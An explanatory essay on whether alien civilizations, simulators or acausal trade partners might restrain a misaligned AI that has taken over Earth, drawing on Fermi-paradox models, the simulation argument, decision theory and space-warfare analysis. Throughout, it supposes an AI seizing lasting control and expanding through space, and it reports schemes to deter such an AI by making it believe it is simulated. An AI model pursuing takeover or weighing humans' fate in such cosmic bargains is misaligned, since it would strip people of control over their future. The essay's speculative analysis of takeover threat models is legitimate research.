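# Would advanced civilizations intervene against misaligned AI, and should that change what we do?

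## The question and the ideas it rests on

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals differ from what its makers intended. Many such systems would only be a nuisance. Researchers worry most about one powerful enough to take control from humans, and they use the word "takeover" for the event in which it gains lasting control of Earth and its future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes severe cases as ones in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and notes that experts disagree about how likely they are. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarizes a starker view, held by some, that activating a misaligned superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every cognitive task) is irreversible because nobody could afterwards regain control over it or change its goals.

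"Nobody" in that sentence means nobody on Earth. There is a small literature of philosophy papers, cosmological models and forum posts on whether alien civilizations, the operators of a simulation, or AIs in distant parts of the universe might stop a misaligned AI, punish it, or reward it for behaving well. If so, a takeover could go less badly than it first appears, and perhaps people should build AI differently today.

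Suppose an AI built on Earth has taken over, and no human institution can stop it. It is about to send probes to other stars because more matter and energy would serve its goals. Who else might care, and what could they do?

### What an outside party could do

Intervention here means anything an outside party does, or that the AI expects it to do, that changes how the AI behaves or how far it spreads.

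The obvious kind of intervention is physical force. Another civilization could destroy the AI's probes or hold the territory that the AI wants. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) offers a hopeful picture in which a galactic network of cooperative civilizations would do this to defend one another. Its reasoning is evolutionary. Some hostile civilizations will always arise, and a civilization without allies does not last long among them, so most of the survivors cooperate. This assumes that civilizations are close enough to help or hurt each other, but no one has yet observed another civilization.

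The prospect of force might also influence an AI before anyone uses force against it. An AI that expects to meet stronger parties in a billion years may worry about how they will judge its record, including what it did to the species that built it. This fear of later judgment involves ordinary cause and effect, with a very long delay.

A third possibility is that the AI's whole world is a simulation. A simulator is a party that runs a simulated world whose inhabitants cannot tell it from base reality, the unsimulated world. The simulator could reward the AI, switch it off, or edit it, but might choose not to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that the purpose of a simulation may require the simulator not to intervene.

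Trade without contact is stranger than any of these. Two parties who can never communicate each do something for the other because each predicts what the other will do. Finally, the AI might adopt a norm by itself because it has concluded that advanced civilizations generally uphold some standard of conduct and expect it of newcomers. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 essay on Bostrom's paper, distinguishes a norm, which persists because many parties expect each other to comply, from domination, where the only thing behind a rule is one strong party that can enforce it with almost no effort.

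Force can stop an AI that has never thought about aliens, and so can a simulator that shuts down the simulation. Everything else on this list works through the AI's beliefs. The outsiders therefore don't need to be nearby, or even exist, as long as the AI can't rule them out. But the protection is then only as reliable as a misaligned AI's reasoning.

### Why the AI would spread, and what distance does

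The standard argument that the AI would leave Earth has two parts, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky put both to the economist Bryan Caplan in an exchange that Caplan (2016) published. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can serve more or less any goal, so a very capable AI is not automatically a kind one. Caplan agreed with this part. The second is instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals call for the same means. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would not hate people, but they are made of atoms it could turn into paperclips.

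The same goes for stars. If each additional galaxy yields as many paperclips as the last, the AI has no reason to stop expanding, and it will settle space as fast as it can. Even a less greedy AI might expand to keep rivals from doing it first.

Other goals are resource-satiable, meaning that an agent can meet them almost fully with a small share of the available resources. Bostrom's example is human beings, who would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one percent chance of a hundred galaxies, though the expected number of galaxies is the same. This matters a great deal for bargaining, because a satiable AI gives up almost nothing by leaving Earth alone and has a lot to lose by annoying somebody powerful. An AI with unbounded goals loses something by giving up any planet, though the loss of one planet may still be small next to everything else it could have.

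Nothing can travel faster than light, and the Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light-years away. If an AI took over Earth tomorrow, astronomers in Andromeda would see no sign of it for 2.5 million years, and any fleet they sent would take at least another 2.5 million years to arrive. Probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could cross our own galaxy, which is some 100,000 light-years wide, in about a million years, so the AI could hold the Milky Way before astronomers there knew it existed. The expansion of space makes journeys from more distant galaxies even longer, and some regions are so far away that no probe leaving now could ever reach them.

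This is why so much of the literature concerns influence at a distance. *What can we say about the cosmic host* distinguishes the region where a civilization can reliably enforce outcomes from the much larger region it might want to influence but does not control. Bostrom describes one way such influence could work. The distant party controls something the AI cares about and decides what happens to that thing based on its own model of how the AI behaves, which gives an AI that understands the arrangement a reason to behave well.

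### The simulation argument

Bostrom set out the case for taking simulators seriously in a 2003 paper, *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* Suppose that a fraction f of civilizations at our stage survive to a stage where they could simulate whole histories of people like their ancestors, and suppose that the average such survivor runs N of these simulations. If each simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, then the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

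fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilization in a hundred gets that far, and the average survivor runs a thousand simulations, then fN is 10 and ten people in eleven are simulated. The share of people who are simulated is high unless almost no civilizations survive or almost no survivors run such simulations. Bostrom concluded that one of these three possibilities is very likely true, but he did not claim to know which. The argument also makes two assumptions that philosophers dispute: that a simulated person can be conscious, and that you should reason as if you were a random draw from everyone whose evidence looks like yours.

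For an AI on the brink of takeover, the reference class is AIs in exactly its position, and the simulated share may be larger than it is for humans. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that most of these AIs may be in simulations, because a civilization that survived its own AI transition would have reasons to simulate that moment many times. An AI might dismiss the simulation argument, as people tend to, but its situation seems relevantly different from ours. Everything it knows about the world reached it as data that someone else could have made up, and its developers do test it in made-up environments.

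### Three rules for choosing

Whether any of this would change an AI's behavior depends on how it makes decisions. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over what rational choice requires, and the dispute is easiest to see in a game against a copy of oneself.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe a case in which you and your psychological twin sit in separate rooms and each choose to cooperate or defect. You know that the two of you reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

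An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an act by what it will cause. It can't affect what its twin does in the other room, and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. So it defects, the twin does too, and each leaves with $1,000.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory chooses the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. If it learned that it had cooperated, it could be almost certain that its twin had too, so it cooperates and gets the million.

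Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, the newest of the three. Its adherents think of a decision as the output of a fixed procedure that may be running in more than one place, and ask, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" Both twins run the procedure, so if it returns "cooperate", it does so in both rooms. The functional agent therefore cooperates too.

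The twin need not be a perfect copy. Let r be the probability that the twin does what you do. On the evidential view, cooperating is then worth r × $1,000,000, while defecting is worth (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Cooperating is worth more when r exceeds 0.5005, so a very weak correlation is enough when the gain from mutual cooperation is a thousand times the gain from defecting. The hope of cooperating with distant strangers depends heavily on this calculation.

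Newcomb's problem has the same structure. A predictor who is right 99 percent of the time has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing in it otherwise. An open box holds $1,000. Causal theorists take both boxes because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one, while evidential and functional theorists take only the closed box. Evidential and functional theorists disagree in another puzzle, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. A standard evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. A functional agent smokes because the lesion, unlike a predictor or a twin, contains no model of the agent's reasoning, so its presence does not depend on the outcome of that reasoning.

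After fifty-seven years of debate, there is no consensus on who is right. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends the causal theory and would defect in the prisoner's dilemma. But one part of the argument bears directly on misaligned AI. Neal holds that a nearly perfect predictor could only work by simulating the chooser's thoughts. The chooser then cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the box to be full or empty, so even someone who follows the causal theory has reason to take one box, and does.

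A purely causal AI may be unmoved by arguments about twins but still respond to the possibility that it is in a simulation, where its actions now would cause what happens to it next. Trade without contact requires evidential or functional reasoning, or one of the less common versions of the causal theory that account for correlations between decisions. Nobody knows which rule, if any, a misaligned AI would follow.

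### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who never communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. *Acausal trade*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, gives an example with two agents. T values time but lives in a universe with plenty of space and little time, while S values space but lives in a universe with plenty of time and little space. To add illustrative numbers, suppose each can produce either 1 unit of what it wants or 10 units of what the other wants. Each ends up with 1 unit if both work for themselves and 10 if both work for each other, even though no message or goods ever pass between them.

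T cannot be sure that S exists. Suppose T thinks there is a probability q that an S exists that will help if and only if T helps. Helping then brings T an expected gain of 10q and a loss of 1, so T should help when q is above one in ten.

T could try to cheat by accepting the 10 and keeping the 1 as well. The LessWrong entry answers that a partner good enough at prediction would have foreseen this and withheld its help. That is correct, but it makes the scheme depend entirely on prediction. T has to infer, with no direct evidence, what sort of agents exist elsewhere, what they want and how well they can model T. The entry concedes that an agent may not find any particular partner likely enough, and suggests that it spread its favors over many possible partners in proportion to their probability.

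A closely related idea is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). In a big enough universe, some agents must resemble you, and your choice to help agents with other values is evidence that those similar agents will do the same. This doesn't require anyone to model a particular agent. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) compares the position of humans on Earth to that of two programs with identical source code in a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison is loose because humans and aliens do not share source code, and how much correlation remains without it is an open question.

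### Where the ideas came from

Rolf Nelson made the first known proposal to restrain a rogue AI in this way in 2007, when he suggested on a futurist mailing list called SL4 that humans might deter one by persuading it that it could be in a simulation. He called this the "AI Deterrence Problem" in blog entries such as *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), and noted a forerunner in a 2004 philosophy paper about deterring a human villain. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discussed a version called "anthropic capture", and *Message to Any Future AI* later revived the original as "Rolf Nelson's attack". ECL developed separately in the late 2010s from work on cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas. The two lines of work met in 2024. Bostrom proposed that a "cosmic host" of powerful entities may uphold norms that bear on how humans should build AI, while Matolcsi argued for the simulation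 approach against Nate Soares, who had argued that decision theory will not save humanity from a misaligned AI. By 2026, people were putting such questions to language models. In *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, a set of written principles based on ECL moved the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro 17 percentage points toward deference to the cosmic host, but moved those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 only 3 points. Most of those tests had three runs each, so the figures are rough.

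### What would have to be true

*What can we say about the cosmic host* breaks Bostrom's argument into a series of assumptions, each of which depends on the one before it. The broader question of whether any kind of intervention should change what people do about AI needs to be broken down in the same way.

1. Others exist. Bostrom thinks this probable, because an infinite universe, a multiverse or a simulation would each suffice, but grants that the observable universe alone may well hold no one else. For routes that run through the AI's beliefs, what counts is the probability that the AI assigns.
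2. They care what happens here. Advanced civilizations might be indifferent, might have a principle against meddling, or might be hiding.
3. They can act, or the AI can predict that they would. Distance limits force. For promises and threats the difficulty is credibility.
4. The AI knows this and changes its conduct. Only direct action from outside escapes this condition.
5. The change is good for us, or for the world. An AI might spare Earth and keep the rest of the reachable universe for itself. Matolcsi would count that as worth having, but also allows that, if value grows in proportion to resources, it remains a huge tragedy. And outsiders have their own interests: Bostrom notes that a cosmic host made up mostly of misaligned AIs with a common goal might prefer that humans fail at alignment.
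6. Something we do now affects the outcome. If a superintelligence would work all of this out for itself whatever anyone wrote or promised beforehand, the subject might be a reason for hope, but it would offer nobody anything to do.

If six independent conditions each have an even chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is only one in sixty-four. But these conditions are not really independent. A universe crowded enough to contain a party that cares is also more likely to contain one nearby, and an AI that believes in distant agents enough to fear them may also take into account what they would reward.

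## Whether anyone is near enough to act in time

Intervention by force requires another civilization to exist and be close. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos where everybody was. Even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in about a hundredth of its age, yet nobody has found a trace of another civilization. Most of what anyone knows about how far away help might be comes from work on this puzzle, known as the Fermi paradox.

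### How likely it is that we are alone

People usually estimate the number of civilizations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven numbers. The first is the rate at which stars form, and the last is the average time a civilization stays detectable. The others include the fractions of planets that develop life, intelligence and technology. Astronomers can measure the first few numbers, but people guess the rest, and published totals range from 0.0003 civilizations to 100 million.

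*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single best guess for each uncertain factor. In its toy example, the chance that a civilization arises at a given star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. The midpoints give a chance of one in a billion per star, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and an empty galaxy is all but impossible. But if you draw each factor at random from its range, 21 percent of galaxies come out empty, because sometimes several factors are low together.

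Estimates of how many civilizations exist are very uncertain because nobody knows how easily life starts. Sandberg and colleagues centered that rate on one origin of life per habitable planet, which is generous, and gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The mean result was 27 million detectable civilizations in the galaxy, but the median was 0.32. They put the probability that we are alone at 52 percent for the galaxy and 38 percent for the observable universe. These results depend on their judgment that the standard deviation should be 50 orders of magnitude. When they drew at random from earlier authors' guesses instead, the probabilities were 30 percent for the galaxy and 10 percent for the observable universe.

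Those figures don't account for the fact that we have seen no other civilizations. When Sandberg and colleagues included it, the first probability rose to between 53 and 99.6 percent and the second to between 39 and 85 percent. The ranges are wide because it is unclear how much we can infer from seeing no one. Failed searches for radio signals barely change the estimates. The high figures assume that civilizations spread between stars, in which case one should have reached us by now.

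More recent work also suggests that radio silence is weak evidence against nearby civilizations. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modeled planets on which life advances or dies back at random, and estimated the probability that Earth would have received a signal in the 65 years or so that we have been listening. Over a wide range of assumptions, the median probability was under 0.42. It was under 0.06 if planets typically need 4.5 billion years, as Earth did, to produce a civilization that can signal between stars.

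### Where the expanding civilizations are

An expanding civilization, meaning one that settles space as fast as it can and keeps what it settles, is much harder to miss. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, gives the simplest model. Each galaxy has a small constant chance λ per billion years of launching a wave of self-copying probes, and the wave then fills every galaxy it reaches. The fraction of the universe filled by now is

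1 − e^(−kλ),

where k depends on how fast the waves move and how long ago they could have started. Suppose they move at a tenth of the speed of light and could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Then half the universe is full today if only one galaxy in a million has ever launched a wave. Near the speed of light, one in a billion is enough. Unless somebody is hiding here, any wave that did start must have started too far away, or too recently, to have reached us.

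The best-known model of this kind is the "grabby aliens" model from *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021). It starts from the puzzle of why humanity seems to have appeared so early. Suppose the evolution of intelligent life requires n "hard steps", each of which would on average take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all by time t then grows as tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand, so most civilizations should arise in the far future. Hanson and colleagues' explanation is that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty space where a civilization like ours could arise later.

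They fitted three parameters. They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, because the model implies that the steps and the time left at the end should be about equally long. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, which suggests about 12 steps. Complex life has roughly 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about 4. They take 6 as a middle estimate. They estimate the rate at which expanding civilizations appear by assuming that today is a typical date for one to begin.

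The third parameter is the speed at which civilizations expand, and the evidence for it is that we see none of them. If a civilization at distance d starts to expand at speed v, its light reaches us after d/c years and its probes after d/v years, where c is the speed of light. We can see it and still be here only between those two dates. If such civilizations expanded slowly, the time between the dates would be long, and we would expect to see alien territory covering patches of sky much larger than the full Moon. We see none, so Hanson and colleagues infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

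On these estimates, expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe by volume, and each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the paper's galaxy density, a million galaxies fill a cube about 800 million light-years on a side, which gives an idea of how far away the neighbors are. If our descendants expand too, they will meet another civilization in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In the two scenarios for which the paper gives detailed figures, even the earliest one percent of meetings are 19 million years away in one and 6 million in the other.

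There could be quiet civilizations nearby, ones that never expanded. Hanson and colleagues assume that expanding civilizations grow out of quiet ones. With six hard steps, we should expect at least one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than ten thousand quiet civilizations for every expanding one. If quiet civilizations last a million years each, the ratio must exceed ten million for us to expect one that is active now.

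Critics attack the hard steps more than any other part of the model. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may be none. They suggest that humans appeared late in Earth's habitable life because the surface took billions of years to become fit for complex organisms, and that evolution then proceeded without needing any very improbable event. They don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* defends it, partly on the grounds that rare intelligence is the simplest explanation of the Fermi paradox. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) proposes the genetic code and symbolic language as candidate bottlenecks.

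If Mills and colleagues are right, the argument from human earliness loses its support, and so do Hanson's dates for a first meeting. We can still conclude that expanding civilizations are far away, because Kipping reaches that conclusion without assuming any hard steps. If intelligence is common and no wave of expansion has reached us, then civilizations hardly ever launch one, or they do it in a way we can't recognize.

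### The self-indication assumption

So far we have used our own existence only to mark a date. Some philosophers think it is also direct evidence that civilizations are common. According to the self-indication assumption, if two theories are otherwise equally likely, you should favor the one with more observers in your position, in proportion to their number.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *quantifying anthropic effects on the fermi paradox*, works through an example. The observable universe has about 10²² stars. Suppose civilizations arise once per 10¹⁰ stars, once per 10²⁰ or once per 10³⁰. The first theory implies a trillion civilizations, at least one of which would almost certainly have reached us, so we can rule it out. An enormous region of space would contain ten billion times as many civilizations like ours at one per 10²⁰ stars as at one per 10³⁰, so the assumption multiplies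 the odds in favor of the second theory over the third by ten billion. One per 10²⁰ stars means about 100 civilizations in the observable universe, few enough that we might not have seen any of them.

The assumption therefore favors the highest estimate that is compatible with the silence. In Kipping's model, the number of observers like us is proportional to λe^(−kλ), because a higher launch rate goes with more civilizations but leaves less empty space for them to arise in. That expression peaks when kλ is 1, where 63 percent of the universe is full. Anyone who accepts this reasoning should be almost certain that humans, or an AI from Earth, would meet others after leaving the galaxy, and that those others would settle most of the same space if nobody from Earth did.

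Many people reject this assumption because of Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment. In it, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely. It does seem wrong that anyone could learn this much about physics without running an experiment. Another objection, which *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* discusses, is that the assumption may not apply to an infinite universe, where both theories can have infinitely many observers.

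The main alternative to the self-indication assumption is the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist, within some chosen class. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, the self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that there are many expanding civilizations in our future light cone, the region that a signal leaving now could ever reach. The self-sampling assumption gives about an 85 percent chance that there are none, but this result reverses if you are sure that planets of small, long-lived stars can support advanced life.

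Which assumption is right matters to an AI that wonders whether it will ever meet another civilization, but it matters much less for rescue, because the others are remote under both assumptions. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes one simulated world that fits our observations especially well under either assumption. In that world, about 7,000 expanding civilizations appear in each volume the size of the observable universe, spread at 0.8c, and already occupy 22 percent of that volume. Even so, the median wait until one becomes visible from Earth is 1.5 billion years, and the chance of seeing one in the next century is about one in twenty million.

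Panspermia, the spread of life from star to star, might have produced other civilizations in our galaxy. But a civilization only a million years older than ours could have crossed the galaxy by now at a tenth of the speed of light. So any such neighbor is close to our age, has chosen not to come, or is already here.

### How much warning a distant civilization would have

Now let the expansion start on Earth, with a misaligned AI behind it. The warning that an observer at distance d gets is the gap between the arrival of the light and the arrival of the probes:

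d/v − d/c.

The table gives this for an observer one billion light-years away, ignoring the expansion of space. The last column shows how far from home the observer's fleet would meet the AI's probes if it launched the moment the light arrived and travelled at the same speed as the probes.

| Speed of the AI's probes | Light arrives after | Probes arrive after | Warning | Fleets meet at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
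| 0.5c | 1,000 million years | 2,000 million years | 1,000 million years | 250 million light-years from home |
| 0.8c | 1,000 million years | 1,250 million years | 250 million years | 100 million light-years from home |
| 0.9c | 1,000 million years | 1,111 million years | 111 million years | 50 million light-years from home |
| 0.99c | 1,000 million years | 1,010 million years | 10 million years | 5 million light-years from home |

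Cosmic expansion makes the warning longer, and for a sufficiently distant observer the light arrives and the probes never do.

With ten million years to prepare, a civilization that far away could fortify its own galaxies and perhaps some of its neighbors'. But when the news arrived, the takeover on Earth would be a billion years in the past, and an AI traveling at 0.9c would already have covered 90 percent of the distance. It would have taken 95 percent of it before anyone could meet it.

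To prevent the takeover itself, outsiders would have to notice it coming and get something here before it happened. For outsiders at distance d, the round trip at light speed, 2d/c, must be shorter than the time between the first visible sign and the takeover. If that time is ten years, they must live within five light-years, and the only star system that close is Alpha Centauri. Even if Earth's radio broadcasts since the 1940s count as the first sign, the limit is about forty light-years. At the density of stars that Spahn and Teufl use, about 1,100 stars lie within that distance, out of hundreds of billions in the galaxy.

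Even those 1,100 may be too many. Spahn and Teufl put the range of Earth's stray radio noise at a few light-years at best, though Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate of about 59 light-years. Even a civilization that picked up an old television broadcast would be unlikely to learn from it that an AI was about to take over.

### Whether someone is already here

The distance argument fails if the outsiders have already arrived. A watcher in the outer solar system would be only light-hours away and could have machines in place. According to the zoo hypothesis, proposed in 1973, advanced civilizations know about us and deliberately leave us alone. The philosopher Magnus Vinding has written about "silent cosmic rulers", meaning a civilization that took control of our region long ago and stays out of sight.

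The estimates above are weak evidence against this. Hanson and colleagues exclude the zoo hypothesis by assumption, since their expanding civilizations visibly change the space they occupy. Sandberg and colleagues allow that we may systematically fail to notice others. The more likely that is, the further their probabilities of being alone fall back toward the original 52 and 38 percent. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space with a signature too weak for present searches to detect, and recommends looking for artifacts instead. One proposal is to search images of the Moon. Such searches have barely begun, so their lack of results means little.

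The usual objection to the zoo hypothesis is that it needs every civilization to cooperate. If the galaxy has many civilizations, each with its own factions, one of them should have broken the rule by now, and Kipping cites earlier work that calls a galaxy-wide culture of restraint contrived. Vinding's version avoids this objection because a single civilization that got here first doesn't need anyone else's agreement. But that civilization would have to be unusual. Every star we can see is radiating its light into empty space, so the civilization must either have goals it can satisfy with very little or some strong reason to leave nearly everything untouched, and it must have kept to that policy for a very long time.

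If advanced civilizations are near enough to intervene on Earth, they have let a lot happen here. How much that tells us depends on what would make them act. Suppose guardians who want to protect the planet's inhabitants from disaster had an even chance of visibly intervening in each of five past catastrophes, such as the great extinctions or the world wars. The chance that they would not have visibly intervened in any of the five is one in thirty-two, so the odds that such guardians exist should fall by a factor of thirty-two. The hypothesis fits the record better if they help only in secret, or only when the whole species is about to die, but each such condition makes it less likely to begin with.

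Mills and colleagues mention a harsher possibility from science fiction, a "galactic immune system" in which an older species checks or exterminates any that tries to spread beyond its home planet. Nothing from Earth has tried to settle another star, so we would have seen no intervention so far whether or not such a species exists, and the lack of one is not evidence either way. There is a little evidence against one version of this system, which uses probes to hunt other probes. Kipping cites a 2019 finding by Duncan Forgan that such hunters generally fail to reduce the number of their prey by much.

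A gardener of this kind would be close enough to stop a misaligned AI, but its aim would be to protect the galaxy, not us. It would act when the first probes left for another star, and by then the AI might have held Earth for years. It would also act against probes that humans sent. If the AI took over Earth and stayed there, the gardener would have no reason to act.

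## Stopping a misaligned AI by force across space

Suppose some civilization is near enough to fight an AI from Earth, or the AI's probes eventually reach one. To police the AI, that civilization has to detect it, work out what it is and what it has done, agree with any other civilizations on who should act, and then defeat it.

Other civilizations could detect an AI taking stars apart for energy more easily than they could tell whether it was misaligned. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on governing settled space, describes a similar problem. Earl, on Earth, has a deal with Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, who has promised to run digital copies of Earl. Andy could run something else instead, and Earl would struggle to find out because giant computers look much alike from space. Another civilization looking at Earth would have the same difficulty. It might see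 enormous machines giving off heat and have no way to tell whether they serve humans or have replaced them.

Their information would also be old. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, applies the lessons of Cold War deterrence to interstellar war and estimates that even a million civilizations spread evenly through the Milky Way would be about 200 light-years apart. An attack would then land at least 400 years after the events that prompted it. Four hundred years ago nobody on Earth had electric power, and an AI could advance much faster than human societies did. Observers could also misjudge what they saw, like the sixteenth-century invader Korhonen imagines, who sees the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear.

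### What strangers would want to stop

A civilization that fights in self-defense cares about what a newcomer could do to it. By Korhonen's figures, a one-ton craft at 99 percent of the speed of light carries as much energy as 131 billion tons of TNT, about twenty times the yield of all the world's nuclear weapons. Any fast starship can therefore be used as a weapon, whoever built it. A civilization defending itself would target such ships, along with heavy weapons and reckless experiments, whether the AI behind them was misaligned or perfectly obedient to humans.

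Neighbors with claims on resources would act when probes entered space that they held or meant to settle. Forethought also worries that settlers in a free-for-all might burn much of the energy they find to launch ever faster probes and beat their rivals to the next star. These neighbors would have cause to complain about humans who kept expanding, but not about an AI that stopped at the edge of the Milky Way.

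Concern for victims is the only motive for intervening that is based on what happened to the humans. But news of the takeover would usually arrive much later, and a civilization that cares about suffering in general may worry more about the minds the AI creates afterwards. Such a civilization could also be dangerous. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future*, the researcher Jordan Stone writes that the most likely reason for someone to destroy a galaxy is to end the suffering in it.

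A civilization might also enforce a rule when it has nothing of its own at stake. The rule would then determine which AIs it acted against. A rule against exterminating intelligent species would cover an AI that killed everyone on Earth, but not one that took power and kept humans alive in comfort.

Neighboring civilizations would mostly have reason to police aggression and dangerous technology, whether or not the AI involved is aligned with its makers. They would have little reason to stop an AI that betrayed its makers but stayed in its own galaxy forever, and they could need to stop an aligned AI that followed human orders to conquer them.

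The difference matters even more if many of the expanding powers are themselves misaligned AIs. *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé 2023) argues that any advanced civilization we meet will probably be an AI, because whatever leads humans to build superintelligence should lead others to build it too. If alignment is hard, many of those AIs came to power through takeovers. They would have good reason to protect borders and ban reckless experiments, but they would themselves have broken any rule against takeover. They might still see a new AI's betrayal of its makers as a sign that it breaks its word, which would be a reason to deal with it carefully but hardly a reason to go to war.

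### Whether an attack could succeed

Defense dominance means that holding settled space takes far fewer resources than conquering it. Millidge (2025) argues for it in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* by analyzing a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, each controlled by a mature AI civilization that commands the energy of its whole galaxy.

The attacker's fastest weapon is a laser. A beam of 10³⁵ watts, using the combined output of a great many stars, could deliver enough energy in a few thousandths of a second to blow Earth apart. It would give no warning, because nothing travels faster than light. Building the laser may be harder than Millidge supposes. He thinks a transmitter thousands of kilometers across could hit a spot a few hundred kilometers wide, but his own figures for telescopes imply that the transmitter would need to be tens of millions of kilometers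 across.

Aiming is the bigger problem, because the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. Stars and planets move predictably over that time, but a habitat that changes course at random could be anywhere in a vast volume of space. A cautious defender would therefore take its stars apart for fuel and spread out across billions of moving habitats.

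Projectiles can correct their aim on the way, but at nine tenths of the speed of light, a defender who sees the launch has about 280,000 years to prepare, and a small push from a laser is enough to make each one miss. Invasion fleets do worse because they must carry fuel to slow down, and braking points their engines straight at the defenders, which makes surprise difficult. Millidge concludes that the attacker would usually use more resources than the conquered galaxy is worth. Even an AI that only wanted paperclips would get more of them by leaving occupied galaxies alone.

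This argument assumes well-prepared opponents of similar strength who are far apart. According to Millidge, the defender has only a slight advantage between neighboring stars. A civilization that still lived on planets and around stars could lose nearly everything in a first strike. The argument also does not settle what would happen if one side held a thousand galaxies and the other held one.

A very fast attack could also give the defender little warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes craft so close to the speed of light that a year of flight takes less than an hour on board. The light from such a craft gains only 0.15 seconds on it each year, so an attack from Andromeda would come with about four days' notice. The attack would need a great deal of energy, because each kilogram at that speed carries as much as ten tons of matter could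 release if all of it became energy. Such craft can also hardly steer, which gives them much the same weakness as beams. They can shift sideways by less than 50,000 kilometers in a year, while a habitat that changes its speed by ten meters per second moves six times as far in that time.

If defense does dominate, other civilizations can't remove an AI once it has spread across a galaxy. They can only limit how much of the universe it gets by keeping it out of their own territory. To stop it completely, they would have to strike earlier, while it is still concentrated on a planet whose orbit they can predict. A beam that vaporized the AI would also vaporize the humans on that planet. To remove the AI and spare the humans, the outsiders would need machines on the planet.

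If attack is easier than defense, outsiders and an established AI could each destroy the other, so each would gain from attacking first. Old powers would also have a reason to destroy newcomers while they were weak, so humans would have been a target long before they built an AI.

### Dangers that cross every border

A neighbor with good defenses can ignore most of what an AI does at home, but not an experiment that might destroy everything within reach. Stone's catalog of such dangers includes self-copying killer machines and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. In the follow-up, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone worries most about killer probes, faster-than-light travel, vacuum decay, and ideas so harmful and contagious that they topple civilizations. Stone puts the chance that dangers on this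 scale are real at 20 to 70 percent, "depending on the day".

Even a tiny risk adds up over enough star systems. If each of 100 billion settled systems had one chance in 100 billion per century of setting off such a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so within a century is 63 percent. This treats the systems as independent, and Stone accepts that the danger shrinks if they all think alike. A misaligned AI that copies itself faithfully to every star is about as uniform as a civilization can be, and most goals would give it strong reason to keep the universe intact. If this risk were their only concern, the neighbors might prefer it to a free and varied human civilization. An AI whose goal was to end all suffering would be an exception, because it might see destroying the universe as a way to do that.

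Physicists have studied vacuum decay, in which a region of empty space drops to a lower-energy state. In quantum field theory, this could happen if the fields that fill space are now at only a local energy minimum, like a ball resting in a dip partway down a hill. If something pushed a small region over the rim, a bubble of lower-energy vacuum would form. A very small bubble collapses, because forming its surface takes more energy than its volume releases. Above a critical size, it grows at nearly the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. Nobody outside would see it coming or be able to punish whoever started it.

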